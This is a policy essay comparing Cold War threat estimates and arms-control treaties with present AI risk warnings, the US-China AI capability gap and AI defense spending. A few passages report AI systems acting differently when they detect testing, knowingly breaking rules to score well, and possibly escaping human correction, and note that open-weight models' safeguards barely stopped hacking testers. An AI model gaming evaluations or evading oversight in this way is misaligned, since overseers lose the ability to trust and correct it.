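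### Fallout and the test ban

Hydrogen bomb tests soon provided evidence for a more successful warning. The American Bravo test in early 1954 released 15 megatons, nearly twice the expected yield. Fallout contaminated about 5,000 square miles heavily enough to endanger life and reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, one of whom died. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, count 231 American, Soviet and British atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958.

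The Atomic Energy Commission denied that testing harmed anyone's health, although its own studies had raised doubts about strontium-90, a radioactive substance that gets into food. In January 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition against testing signed by more than 9,000 scientists. Later that year, volunteers in St. Louis began collecting children's baby teeth so researchers could measure the strontium in them. A government study in 2001 tentatively estimated that fallout from the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 American deaths from cancer. The harm was already happening and laboratories could measure it, so the campaigners did not need to forecast a war.

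Eisenhower disliked the damage that nuclear testing did to his country's reputation. "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers," he told his advisers in 1954. In 1958 his science advisers gave him a more practical reason for a test ban, when a panel under the physicist Hans Bethe reported that it would leave the United States ahead in nearly all classes of weapon. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing that autumn and began negotiating a permanent ban.

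The talks stalled over how to detect underground tests, partly because of a mistaken worst-case estimate. In 1958 experts from both sides had agreed that 170 monitoring posts could detect 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. An Air Force office then reported that many more small Soviet earthquakes would look like explosions, so a ban would need more inspections. Its estimate of the number of earthquakes was much too high. Soviet negotiators rightly objected, but the work was so secret that several years passed before anyone found the error.

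The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and it and the United States tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962. Kennedy was willing to accept five or six inspections a year, but Khrushchev would accept no more than three, to protect the secrecy that had made the missile gap believable. He later wrote that inspectors would have discovered that the Soviet Union was "in a relatively weak position."

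After the Cuban missile crisis, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to ban only the nuclear tests they could detect without inspectors. The treaty they signed on 5 August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater. The Joint Chiefs dropped their opposition after the White House accepted their conditions on continued testing and better monitoring, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. Besides reducing fallout, Kennedy wanted to slow the spread of nuclear weapons, especially to China. He feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s.

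The treaty ended atmospheric testing by the three countries that signed it in Moscow, though not by France, which conducted 50 more tests, or China, which conducted 23. It also made underground tests routine, and the United States carried out about twice as many tests after the treaty as before it. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, concludes that the treaty "did little to limit the superpower nuclear arms race" but slowed the spread of nuclear weapons by making tests more expensive. Some underground explosions still leaked radioactivity across borders, according to the National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013). The public had campaigned largely against fallout, so ending most of it probably weakened the pressure for a complete ban, which the nuclear powers did not sign until 1996.

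### The ABM Treaty

In the late 1960s, opponents of missile defense argued that it would make a nuclear war more destructive. Suppose an attacker wants 50 warheads to land, and the defender has 100 interceptors, each of which stops one warhead if it works. A cautious attacker assumes that all of them will work and sends 150 warheads. If only one interceptor in five works, 130 warheads get through, more than twice as many as the attacker would have sent if there were no defense.

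Bethe and Richard Garwin argued in *Scientific American* in March 1968 that an attacker could defeat the planned American system with decoys and other cheap devices. People who lived near the proposed sites around Boston, Chicago and other cities protested against having nuclear-armed interceptors in their suburbs. Their protests were one reason Nixon moved the sites to the missile fields.

The opponents lost in August 1969, when the Senate let Safeguard go ahead. But on 26 May 1972 Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited each country to two sites with 100 interceptors each. They lowered the limit to one site in 1974. In the treaty's preamble, the two countries accepted the opponents' reasoning that limiting defenses would help to curb the race in offensive weapons. The Senate, which had split 50–50 over Safeguard, approved the treaty 88 to 2.

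Nixon's officials said that funding Safeguard gave them something to trade. This is plausible, because Soviet leaders respected American technology and had reason to fear unlimited competition in defenses. But Soviet negotiators showed interest in limits as soon as talks opened in November 1969, years before any Safeguard site was ready. The close votes had also shown that Congress was unlikely to pay for a large system, so Nixon gave up a system he probably could not have built. The votes for Safeguard and the campaign against it may both have helped to produce the treaty, and it is unclear from the diplomatic record which mattered more.

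The treaty restrained defenses for thirty years, until the United States withdrew in 2002. It did much less to restrain offensive weapons. A companion agreement froze the number of missile launchers for five years but did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry, and the United States kept adding warheads.

### Nuclear winter

In December 1983 Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three NASA scientists published a paper in *Science* arguing that smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and freeze much of the land for months. If they were right, even a perfectly successful surprise attack could ruin the attacker's own harvests. A rival with more missiles would have been less frightening, because it could not have used them safely. Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985) reports that Sagan later called for fewer than 1,000 nuclear weapons worldwide, a level at which he thought nuclear winter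 very unlikely. More than 60,000 existed at the time.

The 1983 model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air and left out the oceans, which hold heat. Later models that included winds and oceans predicted milder cooling, and scientists began to speak of "nuclear autumn". The journalist Andrew Revkin says in The World's *How the threat of nuclear winter changed the Cold War* (2016) that by then the original theory "kind of already did the job". A 2022 study that NTI (2023) cites still found that even reduced sunlight could cause a global famine, although researchers at Los Alamos dispute how much smoke would rise high enough to last. The danger described in the 1983 paper was plausible, but Sagan's threshold was much more precise than the evidence behind it.

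U.S. officials took the theory of nuclear winter seriously but changed policy little. Reagan repeated it to an interviewer in February 1985, and the National Security Archive has published several government studies of it from 1983 to 1988. In *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate*, a report that Congress had requested, Defense Secretary Weinberger (1985) accepted that the effect was possible and treated it as support for policies he already favored, including deterrence, arms reductions, missile defense and new strategic weapons.

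The evidence from Moscow is more suggestive but still thin. American intelligence analysts wrote *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter* (1984) partly to find out whether Soviet leaders were using nuclear winter as propaganda, and they relied largely on scientific and diplomatic contacts and one defector. Frank von Hippel, a physicist who advised Soviet scientists on arms control, told Retro Report that Mikhail Gorbachev had said the theory increased his concern about nuclear war. According to *The Global Effects of Nuclear Winter* (2014), the theory influenced the American debate and resonated in the Soviet Union, and most historians are wrong to dismiss it as a political movement.

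In 1987 Reagan and Gorbachev signed a treaty eliminating their intermediate-range missiles. Gorbachev's remark is the best evidence that warnings of nuclear winter contributed, but he also faced a weak economy, and the 1986 Chernobyl reactor accident had shown him how far radioactive contamination could spread. Nobody has identified a weapon that either government gave up because of the warnings.

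### Development without deployment

The historian Benjamin Wilson (2025), in *Strange Stability*, doubts that scientists like Bethe and Garwin restrained the arms race at all. In the Harvard Gazette interview *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren’t peacemakers we thought they were* (2025), he says that many leading arms controllers worked for weapons contractors and other military institutions, and that they always argued for more research to make better weapons. They justified this with the idea of strategic stability, a condition in which neither side would be tempted to strike first even in a crisis. Wilson says strategists wanted to protect their retaliatory weapons before they had the theory, and then applied it flexibly to defend policies they preferred for other reasons.

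Wilson calls the result a "doctrine of development without deployment" (quoted in Matias's 2026 review of the book, *Strange Stability*), in which a government agrees not to field a weapon but keeps paying scientists to work on it. Matias also recounts Wilson's story that Bethe and Garwin submitted a draft of their *Scientific American* article supporting missile defense, and the magazine's editors steered them into opposing it. Both men held contracts with weapons makers at the time.

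Several Cold War episodes fit Wilson's account. In the same report, the advisers who opposed the hydrogen bomb recommended more atomic bombs for the battlefield and research on using fusion to boost ordinary atomic bombs. Bethe's panel defended a test ban partly by arguing that it would preserve an American lead. The Joint Chiefs accepted the 1963 treaty on condition that testing continued, and the ABM Treaty allowed laboratory research on missile defense.

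But the scientists' financial interests do not predict their positions very well. Bethe and Garwin helped stop a national missile defense, which would have earned contractors far more than research on one. Oppenheimer lost his security clearance in 1954 partly because he had opposed the hydrogen bomb. Wilson could answer that a scientist who opposes one weapon keeps the influence to promote others. Even if so, the public got an end to most fallout and a treaty that kept missile defenses small.

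Wilson prefers to compare arms control with disarmament, which the arms controllers dismissed as impossible to verify. He notes that this argument was convenient for the laboratories. The mistaken earthquake estimate supports him, since it came from an Air Force office and made a full test ban look harder to police. However, Khrushchev did refuse the inspections that disarmament would have required, and he admitted why. It is also hard to show that there would have been less weapons research without the arms controllers, because the Joint Chiefs and the laboratories were demanding it anyway.

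### Why two treaties succeeded

Each government could use its own instruments to check the other's compliance with the 1963 and 1972 treaties. Aircraft could collect radioactive particles from an atmospheric test, and satellites could photograph the large radars that a missile defense needed. A ban on developing the hydrogen bomb would have been harder to verify, because American instruments would probably have detected a Soviet program only when it tested something. Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons included no means of checking on the Soviet Union.

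Neither treaty weakened the signatories much militarily. They could still test underground, and their missiles could still reach their targets. In the terms used for the hydrogen bomb, L was small, so even a government that distrusted its rival could sign without much risk. In return, the armed services got the conditions the Joint Chiefs set in 1963 and the Safeguard site that the 1972 treaty allowed.

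Ordinary people also had a stake in their children's teeth and in what the Army planned to build near their homes. Nuclear winter, by contrast, existed only in computer models. Matias reports a naval officer's observation that officials rely on experts' speculative forecasts when weapons are rarely used, and another expert can always dispute a forecast.

Finally, the Soviet Union had its own reasons for wanting both agreements, including isolating China in 1963 and avoiding an expensive race to build missile defenses in 1972. Two treaties are too few to show which condition was essential. The strongest case is for verification, because in 1963 both governments said they also wanted to ban underground tests, but dropped the idea when they could not agree on how much inspection to allow.

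## Do AI risk warnings resemble the Cold War estimates?

People who warn about AI make both of the main Cold War arguments, sometimes in the same essay. One is that a rival is ahead, and the other is that a weapon endangers everyone. Whether their warnings resemble the Cold War estimates depends on which danger they mean.

### Who warns, and about what

American politicians, company heads and some researchers warn that a rival country, nearly always China, will build more powerful AI first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, on the need to "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". The greatest fears are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do most mental work at least as well as the most capable people, and superintelligence, which would be far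 more capable still.

This warning most naturally supports capability spending and looser rules at home, so AI companies stand to gain government contracts and lighter regulation from it. They would also build the response to the threat they describe, as the Air Force would have in the 1950s. But the warning also supports limits on selling advanced chips to China, which cost American chipmakers money, so the industry's interests are divided.

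Evidence that Chinese models are well behind, or that China is not trying to win, would count against a rivalry warning. Kyle Chan, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, told the House committee on China in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers want AI in factories, hospitals and government offices and are not aiming for AGI. Chinese companies may have other goals. Chorev and Predd (2025) write in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* that leading companies in both countries are racing to achieve AGI.

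Other warnings concern people who would misuse AI, such as criminals who want help breaking into computer systems. Government testing bodies, cybersecurity agencies and AI companies all issue these warnings, which give the testing bodies a larger role. Companies that keep their models private would gain from rules against open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter, because those models often compete with theirs at a much lower price. Misuse warnings mainly support testing, limits on who may use a model, and spending on defenses.

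Misuse warnings are relatively easy to check, because open-weight models reach a given level of skill some months after private ones. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 report from Britain's AI Security Institute, the open-weight models' safeguards barely hindered testers. When one model occasionally refused a hacking task, the testers asked again. Criminals can therefore now use models about as skilled at hacking as the private ones of late 2025 and early 2026. If serious attacks do not increase, the warnings about those earlier models were too strong.

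Academic researchers, safety organizations and the heads of some AI companies warn that humans could lose control of AI. These warnings bring researchers and safety organizations funding and attention. They make company heads sound responsible and advertise how powerful their companies' products are. But Rendall and colleagues point out that many of the experts who signed a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI were independent of the industry. The warnings most naturally support safety research, slower development and international limits.

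Loss-of-control warnings are the hardest to disprove. Rendall and colleagues report that the most advanced systems can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes change their behavior, so a good test result is only weak reassurance. This reasoning is uncomfortably close to that of Team B, which treated the lack of evidence for a Soviet submarine-detection program as ominous. But AI researchers can study the system directly, examining its inner workings and varying whether it seems to be in a test. They also have some evidence of misbehavior, including systems that knowingly broke rules to score well.

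### The bomb Germany did not build

The best-known version of the comparison comes from Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, and Christian Ruhl. Their 2022 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*, discusses the missile gap alongside an earlier mistake, the fear that Germany was about to build an atomic bomb. Belfield covers both in more detail in *Are you really in a race?* (2022).

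In August 1939 Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard, both refugees from Nazi Germany, urged President Roosevelt to support atomic research. German scientists had been the first to split a heavy atom, and Szilard and his colleagues had no reason to think Germany would stop there. In October 1941 Roosevelt approved a bomb program, which became the Manhattan Project. In its peak year the project consumed 0.4 percent of American output.

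In June 1942, Germany decided against a similar effort. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and the physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war. Materials and workers were scarce and needed for other weapons. Belfield adds that Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist in the German program, could not guarantee that a bomb would not set fire to the atmosphere.

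The Allies learned late that there was no German bomb program to deter, and the news changed little. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, heard it from a British associate in the autumn of 1944 and resigned. According to Daniel Ellsberg, a former RAND analyst whose memoir Belfield draws on, officials threatened Rotblat with deportation to stop him from explaining why. A reader of Belfield's essay pointed out that the other scientists at Los Alamos had access to the same information, but none of them left. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the United States tested its first bomb that July.

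Szilard and Einstein judged fairly from the evidence of 1939, so their original fear was not threat inflation under the definition used here. Belfield and Ruhl say the scientists were right to push for a bomb at the time. The mistake was to continue unchanged after the evidence changed. American officials made the same mistake when they kept expanding the Minuteman plan after the missile gap had disappeared.

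Belfield draws bolder conclusions about the effects of the two mistakes. He suggests that the Manhattan Project may have brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade, and that the missile gap brought intercontinental missiles forward by about five years. The first figure is a guess about what would have happened without the project. The second looks too high, because Eisenhower had already given the missile program the highest national priority in 1955, two years before anyone spoke of a gap.

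Commenting on the essay before he and Belfield published together, Ruhl thought Belfield was judging with hindsight. He argued that if a murderous dictatorship might get the bomb first, doubting the threat was not obviously the right response to uncertainty. Another reader objected that Belfield had drawn his lessons from two overestimates and only briefly mentioned underestimates, such as the American belief that the Soviet Union would need ten years to build a bomb. Belfield replied that he wanted AI researchers to remember that mistaken races happen, and was not claiming that they are more common than missed ones. The reply is fair, but it means his cases can only justify checking whether a race exists, since they don't show how likely it is that there is none.

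Belfield mainly worries that AI researchers will one day persuade the US government to sprint for AGI because they believe China is doing so. Spending at the Manhattan Project's rate would have cost about $84 billion a year when he wrote. He and Ruhl also thought AI was especially prone to false alarms. They cite Missy Cummings, an expert on autonomous systems, who argues that a government can fake AI progress fairly easily and that its rivals may then spend heavily trying to match abilities nobody has. The Soviet Union created a similar false impression at a 1955 air display, where ten Bison bombers circled back to fly over again.

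### Safety language in a race

Newer critics think the danger lies in how the AI industry talks about safety. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) starts with Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on nuclear power, and who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr thought engineers should calculate how likely a system was to kill people, and elected governments should decide how much risk to accept. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in ordinary life.

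No government has set such a limit for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that companies and AI safety organizations have instead set their own limits, and have justified loose ones by pointing to a race with China, a practice the two call "safety revisionism". Companies borrow terms such as "red-teaming" and "safety case" from older engineering fields but drop the strict requirements that went with them. The military then adopts systems that would fail the standards it applies to other equipment.

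Unlike the bomber gap, the alleged race lowers the standard that a new product has to meet. The concern is reasonable, and the nuclear comparison is apt, because American regulators kept their safety standards for reactors during a real arms race. But Khlaaf and Myers West mostly analyze language and procedure. They do not show that a particular military system would have failed to meet the standard without race arguments, or that officials would have chosen stricter limits.

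They also argue that warnings of extinction are part of the problem, because these draw attention away from failures that are already happening and let the industry decide which risks count. Rendall and colleagues treat the same warnings as the best reason to slow down. Both views can be right, because people use the warnings differently. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the United States should compete hard with China partly because of the danger of losing control of AI. He thought a "healthy lead" would let the country pause and spend extra effort on safety at the critical moment.

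Aschenbrenner's argument is the closest AI equivalent to McNamara's insurance argument. Rendall and colleagues doubt its assumptions. For the argument to hold, the United States would have to reach superintelligence without provoking China into a war to prevent it, and then persuade or force China to accept American safety rules. It would also have to use its lead for safety, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration would.

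They compare the industry's lobbying about China with past cases in which groups with inside information and a stake in the policy exaggerated foreign threats. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". But they acknowledge that some of those actors believe it.

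### The case for assuming the worst

Chorev and Predd defend planning for bad outcomes. They point to the attacks of September 2001, the Arab revolutions and the Russian invasion of Ukraine, each of which upset a president's strategy. They write that policymakers could see many of the underlying trends beforehand but mostly failed to plan for the hardest outcomes those trends might lead to. They expect AI to cause even greater disruption, so they argue that leaders should prepare now for the decisions a sudden advance would force on them, whether or not those leaders expect one.

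Their examples have the same weakness as Belfield's, since they chose three dangers that arrived. A list of dangers that never arrived would include the Soviet missile lead of 1960. Still, their proposal is more modest than the title suggests. A plan for a crisis costs far less than a thousand missiles, and a government can write one without telling anyone that the crisis is likely. But they also want to "turbocharge U.S. competitiveness", which could cost a great deal.

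Rendall and colleagues also accept worst-case reasoning but reach the opposite policy conclusion. They argue that humanity could lose so much that ignoring the risk of losing control of AI would be foolish even for someone who thinks the fears are probably unfounded. A government that plans for the worst therefore has at least two bad outcomes to consider, and guarding against one can make the other more likely.

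Suppose, purely for illustration, that racing cuts the chance of China reaching superintelligence first from 30 to 20 percent and raises the chance of losing control from 5 to 8 percent. Racing lowers the first risk by 10 points and raises the second by 3, so it makes sense only if a Chinese victory would be more than three-tenths as bad as losing control. If China speeds up in response and racing lowers the first risk by only 5 points, the threshold doubles to six-tenths. Someone who considers only the worst case about China will miss this tradeoff, because that case leaves out the risk of losing control.

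Cold War planners faced a similar choice between the risk of weakness and the risk of war. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning that future officials might "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" to avoid falling behind, as some Americans once said they would rather be dead than Red. Their argument against racing depends on disputed claims, chiefly that racing would take much time and money away from safety work and that a superintelligent system might escape human correction. The argument is much weaker for someone who sees almost no chance of such an escape, though they also warn that a race could lead to war.

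### How far behind are Chinese models?

The rivalry warning is the easiest to compare with the missile gap, because it is a claim about numbers. Several organizations measure the AI gap, which is how far American AI is claimed to lead or trail Chinese AI. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the strongest Chinese model it had evaluated. It chose its tests before seeing the results and kept some of them unpublished so that developers could not train models on the answers. AISI measured only hacking skill. Epoch AI, an independent research group, combines many tests into one index. In *Kimi K3* (2026), Artificial Analysis, a company that rates models, tested another Chinese model on office work. Caixin Global (2026) reports the result from Stanford University's annual AI Index that many news stories use.

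| Measured by | What they compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford, reported by Caixin Global | Scores of the top American and Chinese models | 2.7 percent |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, on CAISI's own set of tests | About 8 months |
| CAISI | The same model, on tests DeepSeek had chosen to report | About 2 months |
| Epoch AI | Chinese models and the best American ones since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
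| Epoch AI | Open-weight and private models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI | Two Chinese open-weight models, on separate hacking skills | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI | The better of those two, on long simulated attacks | Just under 7 months |
| Artificial Analysis | Kimi K3, on office work | Second in the world |

All these figures could be accurate, since much of the difference comes from the choice of tests. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both scored 96 percent on one set of competition mathematics problems. On graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 96 percent. On hard hacking challenges, DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 32 percent and GPT-5.5 solved 71 percent. Easy tests show little gap because both models get nearly everything right. Combining all its tests, CAISI estimated that GPT-5.5 would have about a 93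 percent chance of solving a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro had an even chance of solving.

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, shows the same spread. In July 2026 Artificial Analysis scored it at 1543 on office work, against 1574 for the leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. As such scores are usually interpreted, evaluators would prefer Claude's work about 54 percent of the time. That same week the British and American institutes released a study of Kimi K3's hacking ability. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that it scored 32.2 percent, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent. A business choosing software and a general worried about cyberattacks would reasonably draw different conclusions about how close China was.

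In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that analysts must also choose how to convert scores into months. Companies release models every few weeks or months, so a Chinese model's score usually falls between two American ones. Suppose American models scored 150 in January and 160 in June, and a Chinese model scores 155 in December. The Chinese model trails by eleven months if the analyst matches it to the January model, by six if matched to the June model, and by about eight and a half if the analyst draws a line between the two. In the essay, scaling01 favors fitting smooth lines to the data, which CAISI also does.

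A gap measured in months also depends on how fast the leading models are improving. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the average gap of 8 points between open-weight and private models would equal nearly seven months, but Epoch measures the lag as four months. American models were probably improving unusually quickly in early 2026. When the leading models improve faster, a gap can shrink in months while growing in points, so either side of the argument can cite the trend it prefers.

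The newest figures conflict in the same way. In October, Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that Moonshot's next model had passed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis' main index. In December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put it 11 to 12 points behind the top private models on that index, but reported that it had matched an American model within 93 days on a different index. American companies released stronger models in November, which may explain part of the difference. The two articles may also have compared different settings of the same model.

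These measurements support warnings that China is close behind the United States in AI, but not that it is ahead, at least among released models. The Soviet Union, which was supposedly ahead in the missile race, had four intercontinental missiles in 1961. China has many strong models, and they have trailed the best American ones by between two months and a year on nearly every broad measure since 2023. AISI found that the lag in hacking skill was 6 to 10 months for most of 2025 and then narrowed to between 4 and 7, but cautioned that this might not last because the most recent American models had improved so sharply. An accurate measurement is not necessarily reassuring, because in the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a small lead was dangerous when the competitors knew about it.

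### Have AI forecasts been inflated?

Recent forecasts of AI capabilities have mostly been too low. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, asked professional forecasters to predict AI scores on several tests. They expected the best model to solve about 13 percent of a set of competition mathematics problems by the middle of 2022, and it solved 50 percent. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, experienced forecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6 percent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

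Experts have kept moving their longer-range forecasts earlier. In a 2023 survey, 2,778 AI researchers put even odds on machines outperforming people at every task by 2047, compared with 2060 in a similar survey a year earlier. This resembles the missile forecasts of 1963 to 1966, which were repeatedly raised.

The best recent check uses time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that it completes half the time. In March 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found that the best model had a horizon of about an hour and that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. At that pace, the best model would have reached about 7 hours by November 2026. That month, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that public models had reached up to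 27 hours and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

The seven-month trend was therefore too low as a forecast, by a factor of almost four. METR had also reported in its 2025 paper that the most recent models were improving faster, with a doubling time of about four months. That rate would have given a forecast of 32 hours, slightly too high. The comparison is rough, because METR now uses new and harder tasks, most of them in software. But the alarming reading of the 2025 evidence was much more accurate than the cautious one.

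Forecasts of AI's effects on the world have a worse record and have more often been too high. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years, but hospitals still train them. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI would write 90 percent of code within three to six months. AI did not reach that share across the software industry in that time, though it soon wrote most of the code at the leading AI companies.

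Early warnings about AI misuse also overestimated the threat. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a text-writing model, because it feared that people would use it for spam and fake news. It released the model that November, saying it had found no strong evidence of misuse. The caution was defensible given what OpenAI knew in February, because it had no experience of releasing such a model and a few months' delay did little harm.

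These are a handful of cases, and a systematic count might show something different, but they suggest why people disagree about whether AI warnings are inflated. People who follow test scores have seen AI beat one prediction after another, while people who follow hospitals and offices have seen predicted changes fail to arrive on time. The same split appeared in the Cold War, when analysts counted Soviet weapons far better than they judged what Soviet leaders would do with them.

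Many forecasts cannot be judged yet. State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* tracks a precise forecast that a Chinese laboratory would overtake the American leaders on a major public ranking. It was unresolved in July 2026, and the December figures for Kimi K3.1 Pro do not fulfil it. Forecasts about loss of control are vaguer and further off. Rendall and colleagues cite the 2023 survey, in which 40 percent of researchers saw at least an even chance that AI systems would seek power by 2043. They also quote a 2023 review of the evidence by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that such systems pose a large threat to humanity's survival or that they pose none. It is too early to tell whether those warnings are inflated or correct, and a good record on mathematics tests is not evidence for them.

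### Where the comparison fails

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It found that scholars tend to reject the term "arms race" for AI competition as a whole, because AI has uses throughout the economy and is not a particular weapon. Critics of the analogy also point to the role of private developers, the difficulty of detecting software and the lack of agreement about the risks. Hatz thinks the comparison can still be useful, because it can show why a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

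The Air Force could not buy a bomber until Congress paid for it, so a historian can compare the estimate with the appropriation. But private companies build AI, largely with private money. The Stanford report that Caixin summarizes puts American private investment in AI at $285.9 billion, more than three times the yearly cost of the government sprint that Belfield feared. An AI warning can therefore speed up development by impressing investors, customers or regulators, and it could matter a great deal without changing a government budget.

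Outsiders can test many of the AI systems that the warnings describe, whereas in 1956 only people with secret clearances could check the bomber estimate. Anyone with enough computers can download and run DeepSeek's model, and CAISI publishes its scores test by test. An exaggerated claim about a released Chinese model may therefore last weeks instead of years. But public testing covers only released models, and companies on both sides keep others private. A developer can also choose flattering tests, as CAISI's comparison of the 2-month and 8-month figures suggests. Khlaaf and Myers West would add that many of the tests measure something other than safety.

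The people who warn about loss of control are often describing a danger in their own products, whereas Air Force generals warned the Senate about Soviet bombers. A company usually loses by admitting a defect, so its warning is more believable than a claim about a rival. However, a system that might escape control also sounds very powerful, which appeals to investors. The warning implies that the company should stop, but its leaders can reply that a less careful rival would then build the system instead. That reply turns a warning about their own product into a warning about a rival.

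AI is also harder to count than missiles. Rendall and colleagues write that it "escapes easy counting" and that present tests are imprecise and often fail to measure what they are meant to. They worry that each side could misjudge the balance and go to war believing it would win. A company can run as many copies of a finished model as its chips allow, so even an accurate test score does not show how much work the model could do at once. Satellite photographs settled the missile gap within months because each launcher stood in a fixed place. The nearest equivalents for AI are large data centers and the advanced chips inside them. Belfield suggests that governments could track these, along with leading researchers who suddenly stop publishing. Such evidence would be a better guide than a benchmark to whether China was preparing a sprint, but it would reveal little about whether an American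 or a Chinese system would stay under control.

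## Have AI warnings raised spending on AI and sharpened the race with China?

Officials, advisers and company heads have all used warnings about AI to ask for money, but it is harder to show that spending rose as a result. In 2026 the US Defense Department asked Congress for $102.5 billion for AI and autonomous weapons, and congressional committees agreed to only part of it. The warnings have had a clearer effect on rules, especially those on which computer chips American companies may sell to China.

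### A Manhattan Project without a budget

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a panel that advises Congress, urged lawmakers to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, as Rendall and colleagues recount. The commissioners wanted long contracts for the leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and the Pentagon's top priority rating for the supplies those companies needed. They did not say how much the program should cost.

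Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised Palantir, which sells AI software to the armed forces, told Reuters that China was racing toward AGI. The commissioners had good evidence of Chinese ambition but little public evidence of a race to AGI. In 2017 the Chinese government announced that it meant to lead the world in AI by 2030, but it described an industry spread across the economy, with no crash program to build one very powerful system. In 2026, Rendall and colleagues still did not see secrecy or technology controls on the scale of the nuclear arms race. The commissioners' warning comes close to threat inflation, unless they had seen unreleased classified evidence.

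Congress did not fund the program. A year later President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department program to apply AI to scientific research, and compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. The department's first awards, in December 2025, totaled a little over $320 million, while Belfield thought a program on the Manhattan Project's scale would cost $84 billion a year.

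The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 was titled *Winning the Race*. It proposed more than 90 actions, including faster permits for data centers, fewer regulations and more exports of American AI to allies. Only Congress can appropriate money, and the plan had no budget of its own. Its most direct financial measure told agencies to limit some AI funding for states whose AI laws they considered burdensome. It also called for research on understanding and controlling AI systems, so warnings about loss of control had some influence on it too.

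### The $102.5 billion request

The largest request came in April 2026, when the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked for $1.5 trillion for fiscal 2027 (DefenseScoop, 2026). Of this, $1.15 trillion would come through the yearly appropriation and $350 billion through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a one-time spending bill by a simple majority. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) explains how the department would spend the $350 billion, which included all of the $102.5 billion requested for AI and autonomy.

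| Item | Request | Reason officials gave |
|---|---|---|
| Drones and defenses against them | $53.6 billion | Lessons from recent conflicts |
| Government-owned AI computing | $46.0 billion | Scattered purchases of chips waste money; a lasting strategic advantage |
| "AI-enabled deterrence" | $2.4 billion | Classified |
| Projects to show what AI can do for the military | $0.5 billion | To "stay ahead of our adversaries" |

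Much of the drone money had little to do with AI. It included $16.9 billion for drones and other uncrewed vehicles, $14.4 billion for shooting down enemy drones, $13.5 billion for supplying forces under attack and $4.3 billion for people and training. Only $4.5 billion was for the software that lets drones work together. That software and the other three items in the request came to about $53 billion, so roughly half of the request was for AI.

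Jules Hurst, the acting comptroller, justified the drone money by saying that drones were "rapidly reshaping the modern battlefield", DefenseScoop reported. Reporters and generals had watched this happen in Ukraine for years, so his warning was much easier to check than a forecast about AGI. Officials did not mention China or superintelligence in this part of the request. The case for the computing centers depended more on rivalry, though officials also made an ordinary argument about waste.

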